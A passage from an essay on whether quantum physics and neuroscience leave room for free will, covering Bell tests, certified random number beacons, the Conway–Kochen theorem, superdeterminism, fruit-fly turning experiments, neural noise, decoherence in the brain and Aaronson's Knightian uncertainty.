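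According to the many-worlds account, which Hugh Everett published in 1957, there are no additional particle positions, and the wave function never collapses, so both of its parts continue to exist. When an observer looks at the screen after the atom reaches it, the observer also splits, and one version sees "up" while the other sees "down". The theory is deterministic, but its supporters have to explain what a probability of one half means when both results are certain to occur.

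| Account | Why an observer sees "up" | Did the earlier state fix this? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theory | A chance collapse | No |
| Bohmian mechanics | The atom started in the upper half of the packet | Yes |
| Many worlds | This version of the observer is in the "up" branch | It fixed that both results would occur |

### Where the predictions differ

Bohmian mechanics gives the same probabilities as standard quantum mechanics for every laboratory experiment, provided the particles' starting positions follow the Born rule. The many-worlds account does too, if its supporters can justify the rule. Both are then observationally equivalent to the standard theory, in the same sense that the doubling map and the coin are equivalent to each other.

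Some collapse theories, however, make slightly different predictions. Spontaneous collapses would give particles tiny kicks, which would warm matter a little and make charged particles emit faint radiation. They would also stop large enough objects from showing the interference patterns that standard quantum mechanics allows. Experimenters have looked for these effects and ruled out some versions of the theories. Finding them would be good evidence that collapses are real, but it would not prove that they happen by chance, since a deterministic process could in principle produce the same pattern.

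### How a Bell test works

In 1964, the physicist John Bell showed that experiments can test a whole class of explanations at once. In the version that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt proposed five years later, a source sends one particle to a station on the left and another to a station on the right. Each station uses one of two settings, 0 or 1, and gets one of two results, also 0 or 1. For each pair of settings, let E be the proportion of runs in which the two results agree minus the proportion in which they differ. The CHSH quantity, named after the four physicists, is

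I = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

It reaches its highest conceivable value, 4, if the results always agree for the first three pairs of settings and always differ when both settings are 1.

Suppose each particle carries instructions that fix its result for either setting, regardless of the setting at the other station. If the results agree for the first three pairs of settings, the left particle's result for setting 1 equals the right particle's for setting 0, which equals the left particle's for setting 0, which equals the right particle's for setting 1. The results then also agree when both settings are 1, where the fourth condition requires them to differ. At most three of the four conditions can therefore hold, so I is at most 3 − 1 = 2. If the instructions vary from run to run, I is an average of such values and still can't exceed 2, as long as the settings are independent of the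 instructions.

Chance at each station does not raise the limit, because a coin tossed at the left station gives the same statistics as one tossed at the source, with its result added to the left particle's instructions. But quantum theory allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, for entangled particles, whose joint wave function cannot be split into one for each particle. At that maximum, each of the four conditions holds about 85% of the time, compared with an average of at most 75% for particles with instructions.

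### What a violation rules out

Many experiments have found values above 2. To say exactly what this rules out, let λ be a complete description of the particles before the measurements. The limit of 2 follows from these assumptions:

- Parameter independence: given λ, the probability of a result at one station does not depend on the setting at the other.
- Outcome independence: given λ and both settings, learning the result at one station does not change the probability of the result at the other.
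- Free settings: the settings are statistically independent of λ.
- Background assumptions: each measurement has a single result, and causes do not work backwards in time.

Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) explain in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* that parameter independence and outcome independence together make up what Bell called locality. A violation shows that at least one assumption on the list is false.

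Determinism is not on the list. If λ and the settings fix both results, learning one result adds no information about the other, so outcome independence holds. A deterministic theory with single results and free settings must therefore violate parameter independence. Bohmian mechanics does so because each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at that moment, however far away. An indeterministic theory can keep parameter independence and violate outcome independence instead. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) states that determinism, parameter independence, free settings and the observed results are jointly inconsistent. Anyone who accepts the results can still keep determinism by giving up either parameter independence or free settings.

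The influence in Bohmian mechanics is instantaneous, but nobody can use it to send a message. People at the right-hand station see each result half the time, whatever the setting on the left. If they knew the particles' exact positions, they could tell from their results which setting the left-hand station had used, and messages could travel faster than light. The theory thus combines complete determinism with an unpredictability that nobody can overcome.

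### Random numbers with a certificate

A list of digits can't show that nobody could have predicted it, because somebody might have recorded the digits earlier and kept a copy, as with the program that ran on Monday's photons. A Bell test can exclude this possibility. *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (Pironio, Acín and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) reports the first experiment to do so.

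The team trapped two ytterbium ions in separate vacuum chambers about a metre apart. Each ion emitted a photon, and when detectors registered the two photons together in the right way, the ions were entangled. About 2 in 100 million attempts succeeded. After each success, random number generators chose the settings, microwaves rotated each ion's state accordingly, and the team read the results from the light the ions gave off. They collected 3,016 runs in about a month. The results agreed in 78%, 81% and 81% of runs for the first three pairs of settings, and in 19.5% when both settings were 1. This gives I = 2.414.

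If signalling between the stations is impossible, an average of 2.414 means that a predictor can get at most about 90% of the pairs of results right. Runs that follow instructions known to the predictor average at most 2. To raise the overall average to 2.414, at least 20.7% of the runs would have to do better, even if they reached the maximum of 4. In those runs, the predictor can do no better than guess between two equally likely pairs of results, so it gets at least 10.35% of all the pairs wrong. Pironio and colleagues give the general limit as 3/2 − I/4, which equals 1 when I is 2, so without a violation no unpredictability is guaranteed.

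They obtained a stronger limit by also assuming quantum theory. After allowing for statistical error, they could certify 42 new random bits with 99% confidence, meaning that even a well-informed predictor had at most about one chance in 4 trillion of guessing the entire record. Choosing the settings took far more random bits (6,032), although those could be used again.

They also assumed in their calculation that the ions did not interact during the measurements and that the settings were independent of the ions. The chambers were so close together that a signal travelling at the speed of light could have passed between them during the measurements. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) reported 1,024 certified bits from a photon experiment without this weakness.

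The method now supports a public randomness beacon, CURBy, run by the University of Colorado Boulder with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, which *Nature* published in June 2025. A laser and a crystal produce entangled photons, which travel through optical fibre to stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are travelling, a random number generator at each station determines its setting. Each station records its result before a signal moving at the speed of light could reach it with the other station's setting.

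The experiment completes 15 million trials in about a minute. The raw results are heavily biased, so a computer uses random digits from an independent public service to condense them into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits. On average, under 11 seconds of trials provided enough unpredictability for this. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. The participating organisations publish linked records of each step so that none of them can secretly alter the numbers.

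Kavuri and colleagues list the minimal assumptions behind the certificate. Signals can't travel faster than light, the choice of settings is independent of the devices, the measurements of time and distance are accurate, and the recording equipment is secure and works properly. All of these can be true in a Bohmian world, because the first assumption rules out faster-than-light signals but not hidden influences. So every number from CURBy could be determined even though nobody could have predicted it.

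NIST went further when it announced the service, saying that scientists had proved Einstein wrong about God not playing dice and calling quantum mechanics "inherently random". The experiment does not establish that the world is inherently random. Pironio and colleagues say more carefully that the world is either inherently random or deterministic with signalling. In Bohmian mechanics, the "signalling" is the hidden influence that nobody can use to send a message.

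### Do the experimenters need free will?

The certificate depends on the assumption that the measurement settings are free, which physicists often call "free will" or "free choice". It might therefore seem that an experiment can support indeterminism only if we first assume that people's choices are undetermined.

Bell's own view was different, and Walleczek (2016) traces its development in *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics*. In 1976, Bell described free settings as settings that the shared past of the two stations does not determine. The following year he conceded that this was a mistake, because the theorem does not follow from that condition. Even an undetermined setting could be correlated with the particles' hidden states, and such a correlation is enough to let the results exceed the limit of 2. The theorem requires that the settings carry no information about the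 hidden states. Bell thought that deterministic chaos or pseudorandom numbers could provide settings "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand".

A seeded formula could therefore choose the settings, as long as nothing connects the seed with the particles. *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios* (2026) recounts that more than 100,000 people supplied random bits to 12 laboratories on five continents in the Big Bell Test. Another experiment obtained a value of 2.65 using settings taken from light that had travelled for more than 7 billion years from quasars, distant galaxies with very bright centres. Both experiments make a hidden connection between settings and particles harder to believe. Neither requires the source of the settings to have free will in the philosophical sense.

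### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen (2008) argue in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* that if experimenters have free will, elementary particles have a small share of it too.

Suppose one particle of an entangled pair is on Earth and the other is on Mars, as in the retelling by Boughn (2020), in *Free Will and Quantum Mechanics*. The experimenter on Earth measures the square of the particle's spin in three perpendicular directions, and the experimenter on Mars measures it in one. The theorem has three axioms:

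- SPIN: the three results on Earth are always two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- TWIN: if the direction on Mars is one of the three on Earth, the results for that direction are the same.
- MIN: each experimenter can freely choose among the available directions, and the distant particle's result is independent of that choice.

The proof also uses an earlier theorem by Kochen and Ernst Specker. It identifies 33 directions to which nobody can assign 0s and 1s so that every set of three perpendicular directions gets two 1s and one 0. Suppose the past had fixed what the particle on Mars would show for each of the 33 directions. By MIN, these results would be the same whatever the experimenter on Earth chose. By TWIN, the results on Earth would have to match them. By SPIN, every set of three perpendicular directions would then have two 1s and one 0, which the theorem rules out, so the past did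 not fix the results.

Conway and Kochen call a choice or a particle's response free if it is not a function of what happened earlier, that is, if it is undetermined. The definition does not mention reasons, intentions or control, so a radium atom that decays by chance is free in the same sense. They nevertheless find it natural to regard the particles' freedom as "the ultimate explanation of our own". The proof does not support this, because it assumes the experimenters' freedom and does not explain where that freedom comes from. Walleczek calls the reasoning circular. A fairer criticism is that the theorem derives indeterminism in particles from indeterminism in experimenters, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that experimenters' choices are undetermined.

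Goldstein and colleagues object that the result for deterministic theories is not new, because Bell had already shown that such theories must violate parameter independence, and for them MIN amounts to parameter independence. They also object that, contrary to Conway and Kochen's claim, the theorem does not rule out theories with objective chance.

Conway and Kochen had argued that chance makes no difference, because all the random numbers a theory needs could have been drawn in advance, which would make the theory deterministic. A recording can replace a quantum device in this way for a single program, but not for two distant particles. With 40 choices on Earth and 33 on Mars, the recording would need 1,320 lists, one for each combination. Using the right list would require each particle's response to depend on the choice made on the other planet, which violates MIN.

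The problem disappears if nothing fixes the results until the measurements happen. Goldstein and colleagues give an example in which each of the three possible results on Earth has a probability of one third, and the measurement on Mars gives a 1 with a probability of two thirds. These probabilities do not depend on what the distant experimenter chooses, although the two results are correlated as TWIN requires. The example satisfies all three axioms. Conway and Kochen's theorem therefore counts against one kind of determinism, but not against ordinary quantum chance.

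*On the Free Will Theorem* (Kochen, 2022) gives a new version of the theorem that needs no free choice by the experimenter. A computer could go through the 40 sets of directions in a fixed order until it found one where the supposed list broke the SPIN pattern, and then measure that one. Kochen still assumes that the result on Mars can't depend on the choice on Earth, because light from that choice could not have reached Mars in time. But an earlier common cause could have influenced both. Kochen accepts that randomness does not help to establish free will. He speculates that the correlations between particles might, but does not explain how a correlation would give somebody a choice.

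### Superdeterminism and an agent's options

Some physicists use such a common cause to keep both determinism and locality. They hold that the settings in Bell tests are not independent of the particles' hidden states. Bell called such theories superdeterministic. *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* (Waegell, 2026) defines them as theories in which even a good random sampling procedure can fail to give a representative sample.

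Waegell imagines a goblin that picks the hidden state in every run and also controls which settings the experimenters choose. In a CHSH test, any set of instructions fails for at least one of the four pairs of settings, and the best sets fail for exactly one. If the goblin always steers the experimenters away from that pair, every run succeeds and the CHSH quantity I reaches 4. By steering less often, it can produce any value that quantum theory predicts. It can also vary the instructions so that each pair of settings comes up equally often and the choices look random. In a superdeterministic theory, the laws or initial conditions must correlate the hidden states with the settings in the same way.

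Waegell argues that this limits what agents can do. An experimenter may choose a certain setting in half of all runs, but given the hidden state in a particular run, the probability of that setting may be zero. The experimenter then believes the setting was available in that run, although it was physically impossible.

An incompatibilist will see little new in this, since ordinary determinism already allows only one choice, given the complete past. But in a superdeterministic world, a fact about the particle, unknown to the experimenter, is enough to rule out a setting. Under ordinary determinism, the experimenter's brain and surroundings may fix the setting, but the particle's state alone is compatible with any setting. This difference could matter to compatibilists, who usually want a choice to depend on the agent's own reasons. But the experimenter may still have acted on reasons, even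 though a common cause made those reasons fit the particle's state. Compatibilists can therefore accept Waegell's description without agreeing that the choice wasn't free.

No experiment can exclude superdeterminism, because a common cause could influence whatever chooses the settings. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) says that physicists usually reject it because accepting it would undermine all scientific inference. In a drug trial, for example, hidden correlations might have put the patients who were going to recover anyway into the group that received the drug. A superdeterminist can answer that the correlations occur only in quantum experiments, but that answer needs a worked-out theory showing why. Without one, the usual objection is a good reason to set superdeterminism aside.

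Waegell also says that supporters of Bohmian mechanics and many worlds still have to show that measurement settings are independent of hidden states in their theories. Both theories include a wave function that can entangle experimenters with the systems they measure, so this independence can't be assumed.

### The case against determinism, and a Bohmian reply

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, argue that philosophers should stop treating determinism as the default. They think physics provides no good evidence for it and a great deal against it, and their case rests on several claims about quantum physics:

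- Determinism requires an exact state at each moment, but Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that a particle can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum. They take this as a fact about the particle and not just about what we can measure, and cite the energy that remains in matter even at absolute zero.
- Schrödinger's equation predicts only probabilities, and nothing earlier seems to settle which possibility becomes actual.
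- Nobody has found evidence of hidden variables that would settle it, and Bell's theorem seems to rule them out.
- The many-worlds account does not explain why we experience only one result.
- A finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, so the early universe could not have contained a complete plan of everything that followed.

Their argument also extends to everyday objects. They point out that a large molecule in water undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second, and that chaotic systems amplify small differences. They conclude that the future is open by default, rather than determined except for occasional indeterministic events.

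A Bohmian can answer most of this. Bell's theorem rules out local hidden variables if measurement settings are chosen freely, but Bohmian hidden variables are not local. Bell knew this, and Allori and Bricmont credit him with helping to popularise the theory. On the Bohmian view, a particle always has an exact position, and the uncertainty principle limits what we can know about it. This is compatible with the energy at absolute zero, because in Bohmian mechanics a particle can be at rest while its wave function accounts for the energy. Collapse only appears to happen, when one part of the wave function stops affecting the particles.

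The argument about information is also less decisive than it looks, because determinism concerns the complete state of the world, which no finite region has to contain. A Bohmian can add that a limit on the information anybody could store or retrieve does not limit how exact the particles' positions are. It is fair to ask whether anything in nature is perfectly exact, but we cannot answer that with measurements of finite precision.

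Bohmian mechanics has its own drawbacks. Its instantaneous influences seem to require a universal present moment, which relativity does without, and it assigns particles exact positions that nobody could ever discover. Relativity therefore provides some indirect evidence against it, the kind Werndl thinks can decide between models that make the same predictions. Goldstein and colleagues mention a relativistic version of the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber collapse theory, so an account with real chance may fit better with the rest of physics. This evidence favours indeterminism but doesn't prove it.

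Potter and colleagues are right that philosophers should not assume determinism, but wrong to treat it as refuted. Their strongest claim is that no experiment gives us reason to prefer a deterministic account of quantum results to one with chance. The experiments that confirm the Born rule don't give us reason to prefer chance either, because Bohmian mechanics is deterministic and makes the same predictions as the standard theory.

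### From a quantum result to a choice

Suppose Christian List uses CURBy to choose his drink. If the next bit is 0 he will have tea, and if it is 1 he will have coffee. The bit is 0. Given the assumptions behind the certificate, nobody could have known this beforehand, not even the engineers who run the beacon. If a collapse theory is true, both drinks were possible given the past, but if Bohmian mechanics is true, the starting positions of the particles had already determined that he would have tea.

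This difference concerns the photons and detectors in Boulder. List's reasons for following the bit could be the same under both theories, and a Bell test does not show whether an undetermined step would give him more control.

Most people also choose a drink without using a quantum device. To apply the evidence for quantum chance to their choices, we would need evidence from living nervous systems that quantum events affect what a brain does.

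## Fruit flies in a featureless arena: looking for chance in behaviour

Nobody could hold constant all the influences on a person choosing a drink, but the influences on a tethered fruit fly are easier to control. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued flies to a hook by the head and thorax and suspended them, one at a time, in the middle of an evenly lit white drum 58 millimetres across. Each fly could beat its wings but not rotate, and a meter measured, twenty times a second, the twisting force it produced when it tried to turn.

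In free flight, fruit flies travel fairly straight and then change direction abruptly, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. On the hook, each turn appears as a short spike in the force. The team recorded 13 flies in the blank drum, each continuously for 30 minutes. In two comparison groups of 13 flies each, a fly's attempts to turn made the drum rotate, much as the view changes in real flight. One group saw a single black stripe and the other an even pattern of dashes. The flies in the blank drum had nothing to steer by, but they kept turning in both directions.

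Many neuroscientists think of the brain as a device that converts sensory input into movement, with some random noise added. Maye and colleagues call this the robot hypothesis. They reasoned that if it were right, a fly with constant sensory input should turn at random times.

### Four models of a turning fly

To test this, they compared the flies with increasingly complicated models.

| Model | How it produces turns | How it differed from the flies |
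|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | A turn is equally likely at every moment | Too few long intervals between turns |
| Cox process | The likelihood of a turn changes at random from one interval to the next | The order of the intervals did not matter |
| Branching Poisson process | Ten random processes form a chain, and each sets the rate of the next | Distant intervals were too weakly related |
| Simulated agent | Three linked logistic maps, plus random noise, produce left and right turns | It could look like a fly or match the flies' forecasting results, but not both |

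The Cox process produces many long intervals, as the flies did, so the team also had to examine their order. If a fly waits 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 seconds between turns, shuffling keeps the same six intervals, but only 2 of the 20 possible orders keep the equal ones together. The team calculated a number for each fly that depends on the order of its intervals, and compared it with the same number for 1,000 shuffled versions. The shuffled versions seldom matched the flies' results, so the length of an interval depended partly on earlier ones.

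This rules out random processes without memory, but a random process can have memory too. If a fly's tendency to turn drifted slowly and at random, the fly would have long calm spells and long restless ones, and shuffling would break these up. The branching Poisson process has a memory of this general kind. One version produced related intervals far apart in the record, but the relation was significantly weaker than in the flies.

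The team then used one half of each record to forecast the other. A linear model applies the same proportional rule everywhere, while a nonlinear one gives more weight to moments when the fly was in a similar state. Forecasts improved as the models became more nonlinear, slightly for the intervals and more clearly for the raw force. The simulated agent showed this improvement only when its maps were unstable, and its turns then no longer looked like a fly's. Maye and colleagues concluded that the circuits behind the turns are nonlinear and unstable, so small differences in the brain grow quickly. This inference is indirect because it depends on an artificial agent that never fully matched a fly.

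The blank drum may also exaggerate how much flies turn spontaneously. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, found that a single feature of what free-flying flies saw could explain 93% of their turning decisions.

### Why the recordings fit both determinism and chance

Maye and colleagues call the flies' behaviour indeterministic, by which they mean that the surroundings do not determine it. They stress that the underlying process "may very well be deterministic". The experiment could not test for indeterminism in the philosophical sense because, although it kept the surroundings constant, no fly was ever in exactly the same brain state twice.

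The recordings have at least two possible explanations. The fly's brain might be a chaotic but fully determined system, in which each turn follows from tiny details of its earlier state. Or undetermined molecular events might keep disturbing the same unstable circuits. The forecasting test can't distinguish between these explanations. The agent that showed the nonlinear pattern had random noise built into it, and the test would have given the same kind of result whether that noise came from a formula or a quantum device.

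The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the forecasts exclude all essentially random models. They count only against the kinds the team considered. Werndl showed with the doubling map and similar systems that a random process can match a deterministic one, including its memory, under a given kind of observation.

Robots provide a comparison in which the mechanism is known. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that explore in varied ways under a purely deterministic rule, although an observer cannot work out where the variation comes from. Animals could vary their behaviour in the same way, but this doesn't show that they do.

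### Why it helps an animal to be unpredictable

An animal that always responds in the same way is easy to exploit. Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, gives the example of fish that flee from a sudden change in water pressure by bending into a C shape and darting the other way. The tentacled snake disturbs the water with a part of its body further back, and the fish darts into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to catch because they run away from a puff of air at an angle that varies too much for a predator to predict exactly.

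Variation also helps animals find food. A fly has to stay in a patch long enough to use the food there, but it also has to leave to find food elsewhere. The flies in the drum mixed clusters of turns with long straight stretches, a pattern that can work well when food is scarce and scattered. Trying different movements also lets an animal learn which ones have an effect. In one experiment Brembs describes, a heat beam switched on whenever a tethered fly tried to turn left. The fly could discover this only by turning both ways, and it then learned to make fewer left turns.

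None of these benefits requires objective chance. A cockroach escapes if the predator can't predict its escape angle in time, and a chaotic process in its nervous system would work as well as an undetermined one. Natural selection can favour cockroaches that are harder to predict, but it can't select for undetermined angles over determined ones that predators find equally unpredictable.

Maye and colleagues think nonlinear circuits have an advantage over simple noise because a brain can regulate them. A male house fly chasing a female follows her turns with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, which requires precise responses, while the female benefits from turning unpredictably. Evolution could adjust how much variation each kind of behaviour contains. This explains why an animal might have a mechanism for varying its behaviour, but it doesn't show whether that mechanism uses chance.

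### Free will as a biological trait

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs, senior author on the fly experiment, thinks this variability is the biological basis of free will. He rejects an immaterial mind that intervenes in the brain, and treats free will as a trait that animals have to different degrees and that does not require consciousness. He favours a two-stage model, versions of which go back to William James. In the first stage, partly random processes in the brain generate options. In the second, the animal selects one according to its motives and character. Brembs compares this to evolution, in which mutations arise by chance and selection then preserves some of them.

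His evidence includes experiments on isolated leech nervous systems, in which the same electrical pulse sometimes produces the pattern of activity for swimming and sometimes the one for crawling. In another experiment, researchers trained flies to avoid an odour. When they retested the flies that had avoided it and those that had not, the same proportion of each group avoided it. Each fly therefore seemed to have a certain probability of avoiding the odour, rather than some flies having learned and others not.

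Brembs concludes that brains can choose differently "even in the face of identical circumstances and history". These experiments do not support the claim about identical history, because a leech's nervous system has already responded to the first pulse when the second arrives, and that response may have changed it. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne makes this objection in *Is there evidence for libertarian free will?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), and suggests that the leech could be following a rule such as "If you swam recently, crawl now". Coyne was responding to the philosopher Alfred Mele, who cited Brembs's work as evidence that some of flies' behaviour comes from processes that are not deterministic, though he did not claim that flies have free will. Coyne is right that the experiments don't show that any of these processes are indeterministic.

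However, Coyne also says that behaviour would still be physically determined if quantum events generated the options. This is true only if "determined" means "consistent with physical laws" rather than "fixed by the past and the laws".

Brembs's position on determinism is unclear. He rejects it because of quantum physics, but quantum physics alone doesn't rule it out, since Bohmian mechanics is deterministic. He also says it does not matter whether the tiny disturbances that nonlinear circuits amplify are quantum or thermal. The difference doesn't affect whether a predator can predict the animal, but it matters a great deal to an incompatibilist, who needs to know whether the past left more than one option open. Brembs says it would make no sense to attribute behaviour to an organism if we could trace all of it back through a chain of causes to the origin of the universe, yet chaos alone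 would allow such a chain.

Others deny that the fly experiment has anything to do with free will. The psychologist David Gilden pointed out in Science News' *Fly Moves* that traffic flow and the light from quasars show similar statistical patterns. Nobody would infer from this that traffic makes free choices. Harnad (2018) argues in *Fruit Flies, Feeling and Willing* that free will is a feeling of causing what one does, which no recording of turns could explain. Brembs would reply that a prisoner is unfree whether or not they know it, so freedom can't just be a feeling.

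The science writer Philip Ball objected more generally, in *There's no such thing as a free fly* (2007), that free will is a useful cultural notion that does not belong in science. Brembs answers that scientists have often kept a familiar word and revised its meaning, as they did with "atom". This is a fair defence of his terminology, but revising a concept does not necessarily answer the original question. George Sugihara, who co-authored the study, said in Live Science's *Farfetched?* that free will, if it exists, lies in a middle ground between randomness and determinism. A process can certainly combine determined and undetermined steps, but we would still have to explain how the combination gives an agent control that neither kind of step provides alone.

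### From a molecule to a choice

Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, communicate by firing. A neuron fires when channels in its membrane open and let charged atoms, or ions, flow through, producing a brief electrical pulse. At a synapse, a junction with another neuron, the pulse may release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. An undetermined quantum event would have to affect several stages of this process to change a choice:

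1. The event changes the position or state of an ion or molecule.
2. As a result, a channel opens or a synapse releases its chemicals when it otherwise would not have done so.
3. This makes a neuron fire, or changes when it fires.
4. The change spreads to other neurons and alters which option the person takes.

Scientific American's *The Neural Basis of Free Will* describes how, according to a proposal by the neuroscientist Peter Tse, quantum chance could affect what a person thinks of. A single magnesium ion blocks the NMDA receptor, a kind of channel in neurons. If quantum chance affects when the ion leaves, it also affects the timing of the neuron's pulses, and so which signals arrive together at other neurons. Someone trying to think of a politician might then think of Margaret Thatcher when they could have thought of Barack Obama. Each stage of this proposal needs evidence.

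There is good evidence that single ion channels behave irregularly. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, explains that the membrane voltage sets only the probability that a channel will open, and that researchers have found no pattern in the individual openings. The openings depend strongly on temperature, so Braun attributes them to the thermal motion of molecules and sees no need to appeal to quantum uncertainty.

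Thermal noise may or may not be determined. If molecules behaved like tiny billiard balls, their collisions would be chaotic, but each would follow from the one before. If a collapse theory is true, quantum chance also affects the collisions. Braun takes the failure to find a pattern as a sign of real randomness, but the doubling map, which is deterministic, also produces a record without a pattern. Brembs says that quantum events must contribute to the noise, but that nobody has enough data to say how much.

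Random openings can affect whether a neuron fires. In a shark's electricity-sensing organs, the voltage rises and falls regularly and almost reaches the level needed for a pulse. Noise determines whether a peak crosses that level. The intervals between pulses cluster around whole multiples of one basic period, as they would if the cell sometimes skipped peaks.

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) studied how such noise spreads by simulating a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Synapses are unreliable, and between certain large neurons in a living brain, an arriving pulse releases chemicals only about 10% of the time. The team saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs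 differed more than half as much as those in unrelated runs.

The team also made the model deterministic by fixing the random numbers in advance. When they added one extra pulse to a single neuron, the network's activity again diverged, though more slowly. So if a quantum event caused or prevented one pulse, a network like this could amplify the effect. But the simulation does not show that quantum events cause or prevent pulses in real brains. Its noise came from seeded random numbers, like those of the program that uses a formula, and these produced the same kind of divergence that real chance would.

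A large change in individual pulses may still have no effect on what an animal does. In the same simulation, signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory information to the cortex, temporarily overcame the chaos and made neurons fire at reliable times. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* adds that isolated neurons respond very consistently when researchers inject the same varying current into them, and that noise from many synapses may largely average out. Noise is more likely to matter when the brain is nearly balanced between two options. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) shows that in model networks of this kind, random differences in firing before the options appear can influence which one the network selects. The later stages of the route from a molecule to a choice therefore have reasonable evidence behind them, but the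 evidence is weakest for the first stage, where the event must be undetermined.

### Does the brain lose quantum effects too quickly?

A common objection to quantum theories of the brain is that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum systems in it to stay coherent for long. A quantum system is coherent as long as the parts of its wave function can interfere with each other, which a quantum computer needs. Collisions with surrounding particles quickly prevent this interference, a process called decoherence.

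Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long coherence would last in a neuron. About a million sodium ions enter a typical neuron when it fires. If the neuron were in a combination of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be in a combination of inside and outside, and a single collision would be enough to end the coherence. One ion would have a collision after about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first collision would come about a million times sooner, after roughly 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas brain processes take at least a thousandth of a second.

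Tegmark was arguing mainly against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape, act as quantum computers. Tegmark estimated that coherence in microtubules lasts only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. These figures are a strong argument against coherent states that extend through large parts of the brain, but they do not rule out quantum effects in small molecules. For example, *Human Creativity and Consciousness* describes a model in which potassium ions pass through a channel by a quantum process lasting about 10⁻¹² seconds.

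Decoherence also does not prevent a brain from amplifying chance. A Geiger counter clicks when an atom decays, without having to be kept in a coherent quantum state. Similarly, an ion's position could affect a synapse long after coherence has gone. Potter and colleagues point out that decoherence explains why we don't observe interference between large-scale alternatives, but not why one alternative occurs rather than another. If the outcome is a matter of chance in an isolated atom, decoherence does not change that in a warm brain.

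The physicist Henry Stapp gave a related reply to Tegmark in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), saying that his theory assumed rapid decoherence and did not treat the brain as a quantum computer. Stapp had argued earlier, in Tegmark's summary, that the positions of a few calcium ions at synapses could determine which of many stable patterns of activity the brain settles into. He also believed that thoughts use quantum effects to act on the brain, a much stronger claim that the possibility of amplification does not support.

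### Recent proposals

Potter and colleagues think the comparison with a Geiger counter concedes too much to determinism, since they regard the future as open by default. For them, the difficult question is how people prevent all the other possible futures and do what they intend. This frames the problem of control usefully, but it depends on their case against determinism, which does not rule out Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory.

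*A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It uses a rule of the same kind as the doubling map, but some of the finest details are filled in only when needed, rather than being fixed at the Big Bang. The paper acknowledges that these details are, for practical purposes, no different from noise. If nothing earlier fixes them, the model is not deterministic in the usual philosophical sense, even though its rule of motion is.

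*Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) uses an artificial network to model how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to switch between two orientations. A quantum device supplies the network's random initial settings. According to the paper, this keeps the network unbiased and makes it truly chaotic. But whether a network is chaotic depends on how it magnifies small differences, and a good formula could supply equally unbiased settings. The model gives no reason to think that people's perception depends on quantum chance.

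*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) criticises the libertarian philosopher Robert Kane for leaving it vague how quantum randomness enters a difficult decision. A detailed mechanism would fill that gap, but it would not by itself show that the person controls the result. Tethered flies, for example, could learn to make fewer left turns when these brought heat, so their brains can regulate how often each kind of turn occurs. But if an undetermined event at a synapse settled which way a fly turned next, its brain would control only the odds of that turn.

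## A brain that cannot be copied: Aaronson's unpredictability beyond probability

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson grants that ordinary quantum randomness has nothing to do with freedom. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds, and an atom bound by fixed odds seems no freer than a comet in a fixed orbit.

In the traditional dilemma, every undetermined act is a chance event. Aaronson replies that "chance" usually refers to events with definite probabilities, and that some events might have no probabilities we could discover. He asks whether human choices could be unpredictable in this stronger sense.

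### Uncertainty without odds

Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. Three ways of tossing coins show the difference.

Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but the odds are known. About 19 times in 20, a thousand tosses will give between 469 and 531 heads.

The odds of a bent coin are unknown at first, but anyone can learn them. If a thousand tosses give 620 heads, the chance of heads is 62%, give or take three percentage points.

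Now suppose that a machine makes a new coin for every toss and melts it down afterwards. Nobody knows how the machine sets each coin's bend, or whether it will go on as it has so far. A record of 620 heads in a thousand tosses describes coins that no longer exist. Someone forced to bet on the next toss might still sensibly put the chance of heads at 62%, but the record can't show that this is right. This is Knightian uncertainty, and it doesn't imply indeterminism, since the machine might be following a fixed rule.

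### Quantum states from the early universe

Aaronson accepts that Schrödinger's equation and the Born rule apply to brains as they do to everything else, and that no mind intervenes in them. He looks for freedom in the initial state of the universe, an idea he traces to the philosopher Carl Hoefer, the physicist Cristi Stoica and Alan Turing.

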